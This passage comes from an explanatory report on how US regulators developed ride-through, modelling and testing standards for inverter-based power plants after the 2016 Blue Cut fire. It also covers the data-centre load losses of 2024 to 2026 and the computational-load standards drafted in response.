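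Owners told FERC that even this was too demanding for old plants, because a manufacturer might have gone out of business or stopped supporting the model, and testing equipment in the field could take years. Trade associations said that six companies alone had more than 26.2 GW of operating plants that would need limited exemptions, and that some plants might close if their owners could not document their claims. FERC accepted the point about documents and told NERC to clarify what else would count as evidence.

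A second dispute concerned plants that developers had ordered but not finished. Manufacturers said a new inverter design takes at least five years, and the associations counted 22.1 GW of projects with signed connection agreements or purchased equipment that could not fully comply. In their examples, a 600 MW wind farm in Oklahoma faced $551 million in replacements and retrofits, or about $920 per kilowatt, while a 250 MW solar plant in Ohio faced $19 million, or $76 per kilowatt. Each project could also be delayed by up to two years. These figures come from companies seeking relief, and two projects are too few to show what is typical.

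Offshore wind farms raised a third problem. Many send their power ashore over a direct-current link, which cannot deliver all of it when a fault lowers the voltage on land. The surplus goes into a chopper, a bank of resistors that turns it into heat. A 1,200-megawatt link at full output could put 2,400 megajoules into the resistors in two seconds. Current designs can withstand about that much time at full power. Ørsted, a wind developer, said the resistors then need 30 minutes to five hours to cool, but the standard's allowance renews every ten seconds.

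Louisiana's utility regulator, by contrast, argued that the exemption favoured the owners of old plants and left grid operators to cope with an unknown number of unexpected disconnections.

FERC approved the standard unchanged. It said it had too little evidence to decide on unfinished projects or choppers, partly because NERC had believed that Order No. 901 forbade it to consider them. FERC allowed NERC to consider them and gave it until 28 August 2026 to settle both questions. FERC also warned that the standard might not achieve its purpose if too many plants were exempt.

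It is unclear how much harm the exemptions will do. The trade associations said that exempt plants could still ride through the kinds of disturbance that led to Order No. 901. That is plausible for plants that miss only the frequency limits, but doubtful for the oldest solar inverters, some of which cannot eliminate momentary cessation without new hardware. NERC must report on the exemptions 18 months after the application period closes, or about April 2029.

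### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The American Clean Power Association, which represents developers, asked for the changes, according to ESIG's *Public Meeting Notes* (2026), and NERC opened Project 2025-05 to draft them. The chair came from the manufacturer Siemens Energy and the vice chair from the developer Invenergy, which had itself asked FERC for relief. The resulting draft, PRC-029-2, makes three main changes:

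- Owners can support a claim with manufacturers' documents, a written engineering analysis, test results, or operating data backed by an analysis.
- An unfinished project can qualify if its owner had signed both the connection agreement and the contract for the limiting equipment by set dates.
- A plant on a direct-current link may stop riding through once its chopper reaches its heat limit, provided the chopper can absorb the link's full power for at least two seconds and the owner has agreed operating measures with the grid operator.

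The second and third changes are narrow. The drafting team knew of only two connections of the kind covered by the third that were operating or under construction in North America. The first change could make exemptions last longer because its accompanying definition treats the limiting hardware as an "integrated system". If no compatible converter exists for an old wind turbine, the exemption covers the whole turbine, including the tower and foundation. In another of the team's examples, an entire wind farm stays exempt after its owner fits compliant converters to 10% of the turbines.

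Industry voters approved the draft in July 2026 with 88.12% in favor, although the New York State Reliability Council voted against it, according to its *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). The draft passed its final ballot on 7 August, according to Henry's *August 2026 NERC Update* (2026). Texas RE (2026) noted that NERC had scheduled board adoption for 18 August, ten days before the filing deadline. The new version also needs FERC's approval.

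Meanwhile PRC-029-1 applies. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) gives the dates as 1 October 2026 for larger plants, 1 January 2027 for smaller ones, and 1 October 2027 for exemption claims. The smaller group includes plants down to 20 megavolt-amperes on lines of at least 60 kV, and many of these plants fell outside NERC's earlier rules. FERC's paperwork estimate counts 591 owners of larger plants and 781 of smaller ones. NERC set 15 May 2026 as the effective date for the new registrations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP October 2025 Update Letter* (2025).

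The October date is less firm than it looks, for two reasons. Larger plants that entered service before April 2025 must meet the design duty now, but their duty to perform in real disturbances begins only as they install recording equipment. On 10 August 2026, NERC also published guidance on enforcement discretion for the design duty, because there were too few qualified manufacturers and vendors to make the changes in time. The oldest plants, which include many of those that failed, therefore face the weakest enforcement for now.

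### Ten years from fire to rule

| Date | Step | Time since the Blue Cut fire |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016 | Blue Cut fire | None |
| 20 June 2017 | First NERC alert on inverters | 10 months |
| 2020 | FERC approves PRC-024-3 | About 4 years |
| 2022 | IEEE publishes its voluntary standard | About 6 years |
| 19 October 2023 | Order No. 901 | 7 years 2 months |
| 24 July 2025 | Order No. 909 | 8 years 11 months |
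| 1 October 2026 | Duties begin for larger plants | 10 years 1 month |

About seven of the ten years passed before FERC ordered a performance standard. Drafting and approval then took 21 months, and owners had another 14 months to prepare. The failed ballots changed the standard's content but did not lengthen the process, because NERC still met its deadline.

The delay therefore came mainly from the long reliance on guidelines, alerts and a better-worded settings rule. NERC knew by 2018 that most large solar inverters used momentary cessation, and by 2020 that its alerts had not ended the practice. A voluntary approach was easier to start because owners had a vote on any binding rule and many would have had to pay to comply. FERC could legally have ordered a standard sooner.

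Some of the time was useful, because a standard written in 2018 would have come before IEEE's agreed limits, and the third draft of PRC-029-1 shows what can happen when drafters go beyond what manufacturers have designed for. But FERC took only six months to strengthen the rule for wind farms in Order No. 661-A, partly because the order applied to new plants, so nobody had to retrofit an old one. FERC could have set a similar rule for new solar plants while the argument over existing ones continued. Instead, developers kept building plants that would later need changes or exemptions.

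## How is an inverter plant tested and monitored?

Under PRC-029-1, an owner complies only if the plant actually rides through a fault. Engineers assess whether it will before a fault occurs, using laboratory tests, settings files, simulations and site tests, and they keep checking while the plant runs.

Suppose a developer plans a 100 MW solar plant with 40 identical inverters and one plant controller.

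### A sample inverter in the laboratory

For a type test, a laboratory connects one sample inverter to a programmable power source that imitates the grid. The source lowers the voltage to, say, 0.6 per unit for a set time, while instruments record whether the inverter stays connected and how much current it supplies. Technicians repeat the test at other voltages and frequencies. IEEE 1547.1 contains the procedures, and the laboratory certifies the inverter model under UL 1741. Boemer and colleagues also list a production test, a shorter check on units leaving the factory.

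The laboratory test is usually the only time anyone deliberately exposes the real hardware, running its real code, to deep voltage dips. But it covers only what the procedure lists, so it can miss a flaw like the Blue Cut inverters' frequency error or the South Australian turbines' limit on repeated dips. The result also applies only to the firmware and settings on the tested sample, and an installer may load different ones.

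Certifying the inverters also doesn't ensure that the plant complies. In 2016, Boemer and colleagues wrote about the draft of the new IEEE 1547 and said the industry had applied the old edition only to individual units. The draft required generating sites of 500 kW or more, with little demand of their own, to meet the limits at the point where the whole site joins the grid. For these sites, it added evaluations of the design and installation, a commissioning test and periodic tests.

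IEEE took longer to agree on a procedure for checking large plants on the high-voltage network. It published the performance standard for these plants, IEEE 2800, in 2022. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that IEEE's standards board approved the companion IEEE 2800.2, which recommends how to check that a plant conforms, in February 2026, with publication expected that March or April. For about four years, operators could adopt the standard but had no agreed IEEE method for checking that plants met it.

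### What can go wrong between the inverter and the grid?

In a design review, engineers compare the ratings and settings of the inverters, relays, transformers and plant controller with the grid's requirements. The manufacturer's documents describe the inverter's behavior at its terminals, but the requirements apply where the plant meets the grid, so the engineers have to convert values from one point to the other.

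Suppose the transformers and cables between the imaginary plant's inverters and the grid have a reactance of 0.15 per unit. When the inverters inject reactive current, the voltage at their terminals is higher than the grid's by roughly

voltage rise = reactance × reactive current

With a reactive current of 0.4 per unit, the voltage at the inverter terminals is 0.06 per unit higher than the grid voltage. If the grid voltage reaches 1.15 per unit after a fault, the terminals are at about 1.21. PRC-029-1 requires the plant to ride through 1.15 for one second. An inverter set to trip instantly at 1.20 appears to comply, but it would shut down because its terminal voltage is above that setting.

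Many settings would fail an even simpler check. NERC (2023) found about 5,200 MW of solar plants with protection settings inside the federal "no trip zone". In a survey, NERC (2025) found about two thirds of protection settings did not use the inverters' full capability. Some margin is reasonable, since equipment and staff need protection, but NERC concluded that owners were limiting ride-through artificially.

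About 20% of plants in that survey also limited their reactive power to a fixed proportion of their output, at a power factor of 0.95. With that limit, the imaginary plant could supply 33 megavars at 100 MW but only 16 at 50 MW. Inverters big enough to supply 33 megavars at 100 MW could physically supply about 92 at 50 MW.

Owners are only partly to blame. MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* points out that manufacturers had designed equipment without adequate specifications for how it should behave on the wider system.

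### Two kinds of simulation model

Before a plant is built, a grid operator can study it only as a model. Most studies of large networks use a simplified dynamic model called a positive-sequence model. It represents the voltage at each point by one magnitude and one angle, as if the three phases were identical except for their timing. Simulation software typically updates these two numbers every quarter of a cycle, about four milliseconds.

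An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model calculates the waveform on each phase, typically in steps of 50 millionths of a second or less. It needs far more computing time and data, so engineers generally use it for one region and represent the rest of the grid more simply.

The voltage spike recorded during the Canyon 2 fire lasted 1.33 milliseconds. It would span about 27 steps of the EMT model but could fit between two steps of the simplified one. The simplified model's equations describe a smooth wave, so it would miss the spike even with shorter steps. It also uses one voltage for all three phases, so it cannot show one phase rising while another falls during an unbalanced fault.

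The simplified model can reproduce some failures, but only if its parameters are set correctly. Guttromson and Behnke describe the generic solar model that most planners in areas with a lot of solar power had adopted by 2020. It has three parts. The first represents the plant controller and sends power commands to the second, which represents the inverter's controls and converts them into current commands. The third converts those into the current fed to the simulated grid.

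To imitate momentary cessation, an engineer fills in a table of current limits in the second part. In one example, the limits are 1.15 per unit for in-step current and 1.45 for reactive current, and both drop to zero when the voltage is below 0.75 or above 1.1. The engineer also has to turn off a switch in the third part that can override the table. After a fault, the model can delay the return of in-step current but not reactive current. It also accepts only one voltage threshold, although some inverters use several, each with its own time limit.

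| Failure | Simplified model | EMT model |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary cessation | Roughly, with the right thresholds and delays | Yes, with the real controls and settings |
| False frequency reading after a phase jump | No | Yes, with the inverter's real frequency calculation and timer |
| Trip on a very short voltage spike | No | Yes, with the plant's capacitors and the inverter's unfiltered trip |
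| Limit on repeated dips | Only if the model includes the counter and the study repeats the dip | The same |
| Wrong settings loaded on site | No | No |

The conditions in the last column matter because an EMT model with textbook controls calculates the waveform very accurately but simulates an inverter whose controls differ from those of the real one.

### Testing code that outsiders cannot read

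Only the manufacturer has the actual control code that runs in the inverter, and it usually treats the source code as a trade secret. Many manufacturers therefore supply a sealed model, which they make by compiling that code, or a close copy of it, for an ordinary computer. Compiling turns readable source code into machine instructions that are hard to follow.

The operator's simulation program calls this sealed file at each control step. It passes in the simulated voltages and currents, and the compiled code returns the commands that the real inverter would send to its transistors. The program calculates their effect on the grid and repeats the exchange. An engineer can apply any fault and watch the response without seeing the source code.

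What the operator loses is the ability to find behaviour that no test has triggered. Suppose an engineer tries ten depths of voltage dip and ten durations, making 100 runs. To cover every sequence of three such dips would take a million runs, or almost two years at a minute each, and the South Australian storm caused six dips. A person reading the source might spot a counter that shuts the turbine down after a certain number of dips. (Testers of neural networks have a similar problem, and reading the code helps them much less.)

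The operator cannot easily confirm that the sealed file matches the firmware on the site and includes every protective function. The file may stop working when the simulation software changes, and then only the manufacturer can rebuild it.

NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) urges planners to request documents in place of access to the code: reports comparing the model's response with measurements from the real product, reports matching each setting in the model to one in the equipment, and signed statements about the model's quality. These documents are useful, but they mostly come from the company whose code is being checked.

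FERC's connection rules call for owners to submit both a standard model and a manufacturer-specific one to planners, but RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date* (2025) reports that only 7% did.

### The real controller on a simulated grid

Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the real controller, so there is no need to ask whether a model of it matches the product. Engineers remove the control board from the power equipment and wire it to a computer that simulates the grid, the transistors and the solar panels. The computer produces small electrical signals like those from the inverter's sensors. The board reacts as it would on site and sends its switching commands back to the computer, which calculates their effect on the simulated voltage.

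The computer has to keep up with the board, which runs in real time. If each simulation step covers 50 millionths of a second, the computer must finish calculating it within that time, which limits how much of the grid the simulation can include.

After the Blue Cut fire, manufacturers reproduced the false frequency reading by playing recorded voltages into their inverters. At Odessa in 2021, some inverters raised the voltage at their own terminals and then tripped because it was too high. A closed-loop test can reproduce this failure because the inverter's output changes the voltage it measures next. Playback uses a fixed recording, so it can reproduce the failure only if the recording already contains the voltage rise.

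The method tests the real firmware on its real processor, including the timing, which a compiled copy on another computer may not reproduce. It does not test the transistors or sensors that the simulator replaces, and like any test, it covers only the faults someone chose to simulate.

Grid operators do not yet rely on it routinely. ERCOT recorded in February 2026 that a NERC working group had made "some progress" on checking models of inverters and plant controllers against such tests. The group was also developing numerical "windows", which are limits the model's output must stay within for a computer to accept it. Without these limits, engineers tend to overlay two curves and judge by eye whether they match. According to Henry, NERC released a draft paper on validating equipment models for comment in August 2026.

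### The connection study

The grid operator adds the plant's models to a simulation of the network and applies faults under different conditions, like a sunny afternoon with little demand. This can reveal problems that no test of a single inverter would, such as an oscillation between two plants or a grid too weak to hold the inverters' angle steady.

The study can only be as good as the models, and the developer may switch to another inverter or adjust the controls while the study is under way. ERCOT therefore requires ride-through data with the application, again at registration, and before each of two later approvals. NERC urges owners to settle the control design early so that the operator studies the plant that the developer will build.

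Federal rules do not yet settle when an operator must run an EMT study. NERC drafted a revision of FAC-002, its standard for connection studies, as part of a project on EMT modelling, but the draft failed its first ballot in November 2025. The drafting team planned a second ballot for September 2026, but by late August Henry listed the project as on hold.

The last standards required by Order No. 901 are due in November 2026 and will govern the wider studies that planners and operators carry out after plants connect. By late August, industry voters had given final approval to TPL-001-6, on planning studies, which was due to go to NERC's board next. TOP-003-9 and FAC-011-5, on operational studies, had passed a ballot on 7 August but still needed a final one. All three need FERC's approval before they become binding.

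### Switching the plant on

Commissioning is the first chance to compare the finished plant with the plant in the study. Staff check the wiring, read the settings out of the inverters, and make small changes to see how the plant reacts. They might command the controller to raise the voltage slightly, or send it a false frequency signal to see whether the plant's output changes as it should.

Commissioning rarely tests ride-through because testers do not normally short-circuit a high-voltage line. But it can confirm that the 40 inverters have the settings that the operator studied. Some plants in the 2023 Utah disturbance would have failed this check because their ride-through settings were switched off or they had two conflicting records of their protection settings.

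A small staged test can also mislead. NERC warns against using the criteria for real frequency events to judge a plant's frequency response in such a test, and wants grid operators to publish separate criteria for these tests.

NERC has been drafting a guideline that covers commissioning, as well as monitoring and model checks after a plant starts up. It was reviewing public comments on the draft in August 2026. Until the guideline is finished, how thoroughly anyone checks a plant's settings depends largely on the owner and on local rules.

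### Do the models match the plants?

In June 2024, NERC sent owners a Level 2 alert asking for their plants' settings and models. So few replied by the September deadline that NERC extended it to November. Several large owners had trouble finding even basic plant controller settings, and some left the whole form to manufacturers or consultants.

NERC then compared the data for 150 plants. The table shows how often the settings owners reported from the field matched each of two models: the owner's simplified model file and the model of the whole grid that planners share.

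| Setting | Match with the owner's model | Match with the grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it responds to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| How strongly it responds to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 42% | 35% |
| How far frequency must rise before it responds | 40% | 33% |
| Low voltage at which it enters ride-through mode | 38% | 27% |
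| High voltage at which it enters ride-through mode | 52% | 37% |

Owners had also typed their model settings into the form by hand. For the low-voltage threshold, those entries matched their model files 93% of the time. Since both sets of model settings matched the plants poorly, this agreement suggests that the numbers came from a template or an earlier design rather than from the equipment.

Owners reported the field figures themselves, so some mismatches may be reporting errors. The percentages also don't show how large the differences were, and a model that allows only one threshold cannot match an inverter that uses several. Even so, a planner simulating these plants would have used the wrong low-voltage threshold for most of them.

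### The Level 3 alert of May 2025

These findings led NERC to issue its strongest kind of alert on 20 May 2025. By then it had analysed major events since 2016 in which the grid lost more than 15,000 MW in total, about two thirds of it since 2020. Routine planning studies had predicted none of these events, and NERC's own simulations could not reproduce them.

The alert contains four "essential actions":

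- Transmission owners and planners should publish detailed performance requirements, including how fast a plant must recover after a fault.
- Planners should check models against measurements and against the settings on site.
- They should review the plants already operating, correct the problems they find and update the models.
- Plant owners should keep accurate models, confirm that the finished plant matches the one in the study, and control later changes.

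Recipients had to reply by 18 August 2025, but they faced no penalty for declining to act. Grid companies without suitable requirements could say that they would add them in 2025, 2026 or 2027, or that they had no plans to. NERC asked owners whether they had a process for comparing a plant's real performance with its model after a disturbance, and another for telling grid companies about changes. *September 2025 Update on NERC IBR-Related Activities* (Henry, 2025) presents the first results and highlights these two questions.

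A "yes" to either question is weak evidence, because a company can have a written process and still not know its plant's settings. Texas RE planned to follow up on the answers with owners and planners. NERC had conceded in April 2025 that the alert would leave repairs to each company's discretion. It thought FERC could fix the problem more efficiently, and make the repairs mandatory, by updating its standard connection agreements.

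### Binding rules for models

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved five modelling standards and three definitions on 19 February. The definitions cover distributed energy resources, model verification and model validation. Model verification means reviewing documents to confirm that a model's structure and settings represent the equipment. Model validation means comparing the simulation with measured behaviour.

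Suppose a fault recorder shows the imaginary plant returning to 100 MW in 1.6 seconds, but its model takes only 0.8. Engineers check the inverters' ramp setting and find that it matches the model. That part of verification has passed, but validation has failed, so the model must be missing something, perhaps a limit in the plant controller like the one that slowed recovery at Canyon 2. Conversely, a model with several wrong settings may match one recorded fault by luck and fail to match the next.

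The standards divide the work as follows:

| Standard | Main duty |
|---|---|
| MOD-026-2 | Owners verify and validate the models of their plants, and supply EMT models for inverter plants |
| MOD-032-2 | Planners specify the modelling data they need, and owners and others provide it |
| MOD-033-3 | Planners compare the model of their whole system with its real behaviour at least every 24 months |
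| IRO-010-6 and TOP-003-8 | Operators ask for data specific to inverters, and use models consistent with the planners' |

MOD-026-2 makes a large exception for plants that entered service before it took effect. The owner of such a plant has to supply an EMT model only if the planner asks for one and the manufacturer still supports one. An owner who claims that the manufacturer no longer supports the model must document this.

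Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, asked FERC to remove the exception for unsupported plants. They said simplified models alone are inadequate where there are many inverters, and planners are less able than owners to get better ones. They also feared that the exception would give manufacturers less reason to maintain models for a plant's whole life. NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to stress the plant deliberately to learn how it behaves, which could endanger the grid. Planners could instead use a generic EMT model with settings taken from similar plants.

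FERC sided with NERC and expected the exception to affect few plants. NERC is right about the cost and the risk, but a generic model is a poor substitute. The Blue Cut failure came from the way one manufacturer calculated frequency, and a model of a similar plant from another company would not have included that calculation.

New plants cannot avoid the requirement as easily. FERC clarified that a developer must still provide a validated EMT model under the connection rules if the operator uses EMT simulation in its study.

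### Recording a fault and explaining a loss

Validation requires measurements, but in 2016 the main record of solar output was a reading about every four seconds. PRC-028-1 requires owners to install better equipment that records when switches open and close, the voltage and current waveforms during a fault, and slower changes over a longer period. Owners have until 2030 to install all of it, though FERC notes that they can ask for more time if, for example, suppliers cannot deliver.

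A recorder at the grid connection would show that the imaginary plant lost 60 MW and how quickly, but not necessarily which of the 40 inverters stopped or why. To find that out, investigators also need the inverters' fault codes and, preferably, waveforms from inside the plant. Only one plant could provide such waveforms after the 2021 Odessa disturbance.

PRC-030-1 requires owners to notice and investigate unexpected losses of output. Texas RE (2025) lists the standard's effective date as 1 October 2026. Texas already had a similar process, which ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2025) describes. The owner investigates the failure, finds the root cause, prepares a plan to correct it, validates the plant's model against the event and reports to ERCOT. Validating the model is important because otherwise the owner might repair the plant while planners keep simulating it as it was before the repair.

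Putting the duty on each owner also catches smaller failures. NERC's event-analysis programme still had a 500 MW threshold in August 2026, although it was due for review. The imaginary plant could never reach that threshold alone. In Texas, every ride-through failure in 2025 was below 500 MW. Usually, individual wind turbines had tripped, with fault codes that pointed to backup power supplies, vibration sensors and other parts.

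At some of the Texas plants, the plant controllers measured the frequency wrongly during faults and then interfered with turbines and inverters that were working properly. The Blue Cut fix had added a delay to the inverter's own frequency trip, but a controller one level higher can make the same kind of error.

PRC-030-1's weakness is that it relies on owners to investigate their own plants. After Odessa, most owners had noticed nothing unusual until someone asked them. Grid operators' records provide a partial check. In June 2026, FERC also approved a change to another standard, EOP-004, on reporting events at inverter plants.

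### When the software changes

All of this evidence describes the plant at one moment. Suppose that two years after start-up, the manufacturer releases new firmware to prevent an unnecessary trip. A technician installs it on all 40 inverters, and the update resets their voltage limits to the factory defaults. The plant still produces power normally, so nobody notices the error until the next grid fault, when the inverters trip together.

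NERC warned of this kind of reset in the 2025 alert. It urged owners to tell planners about each update and, before installing it, to record the firmware version, check that the update does not alter other settings, and make sure that the model and the equipment change together. NERC's earlier alert had also recommended studying any change that affects the plant's performance before the owner makes it.

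The binding rules are looser, and a plant does not automatically go back through the connection process after an update. Under the existing FAC-002, each planning coordinator decides which "qualified changes" require a new study. MOD-026-2 requires owners to report changes to the model or its settings. ERCOT more specifically requires owners to update their ride-through data after any change to equipment or control settings that affects the plant's response at the grid connection, and it contacts them every year to check that the data are current.

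A faulty software update could affect many plants, because five manufacturers accounted for 83.1% of the capacity that owners reported to NERC. If one of them released the same mistake to all its customers, it would create a common-cause failure across a region, and each owner might see only a routine update.

Strict control of changes can also delay repairs. The frequency fix after the Blue Cut fire spread quickly, and requiring a full new study of every plant would probably have slowed it. At ERCOT's meeting in February 2026, one participant said owners were waiting for Texas to finish its review of ride-through capability before changing their equipment, and expected fewer failures after the changes. A planner could reasonably accept a longer trip delay after a quick check but require new simulations for a rewritten control loop. To tell the two apart, the planner needs an accurate account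 of what the manufacturer changed.

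## Did later devices get their rules before an incident?

The lessons of the Blue Cut fire took ten years to become a binding federal rule. Grid operators acted sooner on grid-forming inverters, writing specifications before many were in service, though these are largely optional. Data centres had no comparable rules when 1,500 MW of them disconnected from the grid in Virginia in July 2024, and as of late 2026 there is still no federal standard requiring them to stay connected through a fault.

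### Grid-forming inverters

Unlike a grid-following inverter, a grid-forming one holds its own voltage steady for the first moments of a disturbance, so its current depends on the difference between that voltage and the grid's. Suppose the two voltages are equal and in step, with a reactance of 0.3 per unit between them. If the grid's phase jumps by 5 degrees, a current of about 0.29 per unit flows before the software has calculated anything. A slower control loop then adjusts the inverter's frequency according to the power it is delivering, much as a rotor slows under load. A jump of 60 degrees would produce 3.3 per unit, far more than the transistors can normally carry. The software would then have to cap the current, and the inverter would no longer hold its voltage steady.

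Great Britain's Grid Code has contained a grid-forming specification since February 2022. The plant's power must start responding to a phase jump within 5 milliseconds. The developer declares the largest jump the plant can absorb without capping its current, and the code suggests 5 degrees. The plant must also remain stable through a jump of 60 degrees. Developers demonstrate compliance by simulating phase jumps, frequency ramps and short circuits.

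The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) published its *Voluntary Specification for Grid-forming Inverters* in May 2023 and a framework of simulation tests in January 2024. One of the core requirements is that a grid-forming plant survive the loss of the last synchronous machine. To test this, an engineer simulates a small network, disconnects its only synchronous machine, and checks that the plant keeps the voltage and frequency steady. A grid-following inverter couldn't do this because it would have no voltage to follow. The test follows from the purpose of a grid-forming inverter, so AEMO didn't need an accident to think of it.

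AEMO's specification is voluntary. The British one is part of a binding code, but developers can choose whether to offer grid-forming capability. Those who do, for example under a contract to help stabilise the grid, must meet the specification. In the United States, PRC-029-1 applies to both grid-following and grid-forming inverters, but it does not require owners to make their plants grid-forming.

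These specifications were written before grid-forming batteries were widely used, but after problems had appeared with inverter controls. In 2019, AEMO had to halve the output of five solar farms in a weak part of the Australian grid because their controls could cause voltage oscillations. Engineers had also been able to learn from early projects, such as a 30 MW grid-forming battery that entered service in South Australia in 2018. The task was easier than regulating momentary cessation because few existing plants needed changes and grid operators wanted to buy what grid-forming batteries could do, which gave manufacturers a reason to meet the specification.

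### How 1,500 MW of data centres left the grid

NERC calls data centres, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines "computational loads". They consume power rather than supply it, but power electronics and software determine whether they stay connected during a fault.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to reconnect it three times, in case the fault had cleared. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, this produced six faults in 82 seconds, and breakers cleared each one in 42 to 66 milliseconds. Voltage in the area fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit. About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, dropped off the grid without any utility disconnecting it.

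The data centres had switched to backup power. When the grid voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) powers the load, usually from batteries. Many types return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. With another type, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, staff typically have to switch the load back by hand.

Most of the lasting loss came from data centres that count voltage disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them manually. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and stayed off for hours.

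This is nearly the same flaw that investigators found in South Australian wind turbines eight years earlier. PRC-029-1 would forbid it in a solar plant, because the standard requires plants to ride through four dips within ten seconds, and no more than two of the Virginia dips fell within any ten seconds. But the standard applies only to generators.

Losing demand has the opposite effect from losing generation, so the frequency rose, reaching 60.047 Hz and taking about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

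PJM, the grid operator for a region that includes Virginia, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW of demand in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected after a normally cleared fault. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two groups add up to more than 3,800 MW, the figure that matches the fall PJM saw in overall demand. Generators had disconnected in a similar sequence in Spain in 2025, but that cascade ended in a blackout.

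People inside the data centres might not have noticed a problem. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* is a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services. He argues that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to batteries barely disrupts a data centre, but losing power to its servers is very harmful, so designers chose cautious thresholds and reused the same designs across campuses. This is a common-cause failure like the one on the solar roofs, except that each device was protecting its owner's equipment rather than following a rule.

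### From a task force to draft standards

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the Virginia event. In its incident review, published in January 2025, NERC asked whether large loads should have to register with it. Reliability Standards could not apply to them unless they registered.

NERC's *Industry Recommendation* (2025), a Level 2 alert issued in September 2025, asked grid companies to set performance criteria for large loads, study how much demand one fault could remove, and improve commissioning, communication and demand forecasts. Recipients had to answer the alert's questions by 28 January 2026, but faced no penalty for ignoring its recommendations. NERC concluded from the replies that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

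A Level 3 alert followed on 4 May 2026, only the third that NERC had ever issued, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions, which were again voluntary and addressed to grid companies. Several of them apply methods from inverter plants:

- Planners should collect UPS settings, including the voltage and delay at which a site will reconnect, and model the computers separately from the cooling equipment.
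- Commissioning should include raising and lowering the voltage by 10%, if possible, with the computers installed and running.
- Grid companies should install fault recorders.
- A change of use, such as converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training, should count as a change that can trigger a new study.

On 16 July 2026, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* required NERC to file the first binding standards by 31 December and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC also expected the registration rules by 31 December.

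The three drafts would apply to grid companies and to two new categories of company, Computational Load Owners and Computational Load Operators (Mali, 2026, *Reliability Compliance Update*).

| Draft standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Connection requirements, studies, commissioning, later changes and modelling data |
| CLO-002 | Operating data, communications, and responses to grid operators' instructions |
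| CLO-003 | Coordination of protection settings, and recording of disturbances |

Under CLO-001, planners would have to study each new site's effect on the grid and publish which later changes need another study. According to slides from ERCOT (2026), the modelling data must cover at least a site's settings and capabilities for tripping, ride-through and recovery, its share of computing equipment, and its expected uses. Owners would therefore have to disclose how their sites behave during a fault, but PJM says this first set contains no minimum ride-through requirement for voltage or frequency. PJM expects one in 2027. A working group's proposal to start drafting a standard on disturbance performance was open for comment until 24 September 2026.

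The three drafts passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

### What data-centre owners object to

In April 2026, NERC proposed to register sites of 20 MW or more that connect at 60 kV or above and have more than 1 MW of computing equipment. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warned developers about the burden of compliance and a substantial risk of enforcement by FERC. Savalia pointed out that the threshold would cover many smaller companies that did not expect the rules to apply to them.

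NERC revised its registration proposal in August after comments. By October, the rules would apply only to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). This spares smaller owners, but it could repeat a weakness of the early solar rules. Thirty 45 MW data centres with the same UPS settings could disconnect 1,350 MW of load in one fault, and none would be subject to the standards.

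Savalia says staying connected would also let disturbances reach further into a building than current designs allow. Some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to vendors' firmware or a redesign that takes years, and some existing equipment cannot stay connected at all. He still urges data-centre companies to act, partly because planners will otherwise assume the worst. ERCOT advises modelling sites with uncertain settings as tripping when voltage stays below 0.75 per unit for 20 milliseconds, with no recovery for the rest of the simulation. Under that assumption, the Virginia data centres would have disconnected at the first dip, but most of the lasting loss actually came at the third.

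He also asks utilities to tell data-centre engineers the timing of automatic reconnection on nearby lines, because the engineers cannot coordinate their settings with it otherwise. In Virginia, a longer pause before the third fault might have kept the counters from reaching three within a minute.

### Two years against ten

| Step | Solar inverters, from the Blue Cut fire | Computational loads, from the Virginia event |
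|---|---|---|
| First NERC alert | 10 months | 1 year 2 months |
| Level 3 alert | 8 years 9 months | 1 year 10 months |
| FERC orders binding standards | 7 years 2 months | 2 years |
| NERC files standards | 8 years 3 months (ride-through) | About 2 years 4 months (no ride-through) |
| Federal ride-through duty begins | 10 years 1 month | Not yet |

Texas was faster. *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026) reports that the state's utility commission voted unanimously on 9 July 2026 for ride-through rules meant to keep data centres online. Savalia gives their effective date as 1 August, about two years after the Virginia event. But Texas had ride-through failures of its own before that event. ERCOT's list of them, in conference slides from NERC (2026), starts with a single industrial load in March 2023, almost three and a half years before the rules' effective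 date.

The federal comparison is also less favourable than the table suggests, because data centres still lack a ride-through standard, the rule that would have prevented the losses. PRC-029-1 took 23 months from filing to its first binding date. If NERC files a ride-through standard for data centres in mid-2027 and it takes as long to become binding, it will take effect in mid-2029, about five years after the Virginia event, or half the time it took for solar.

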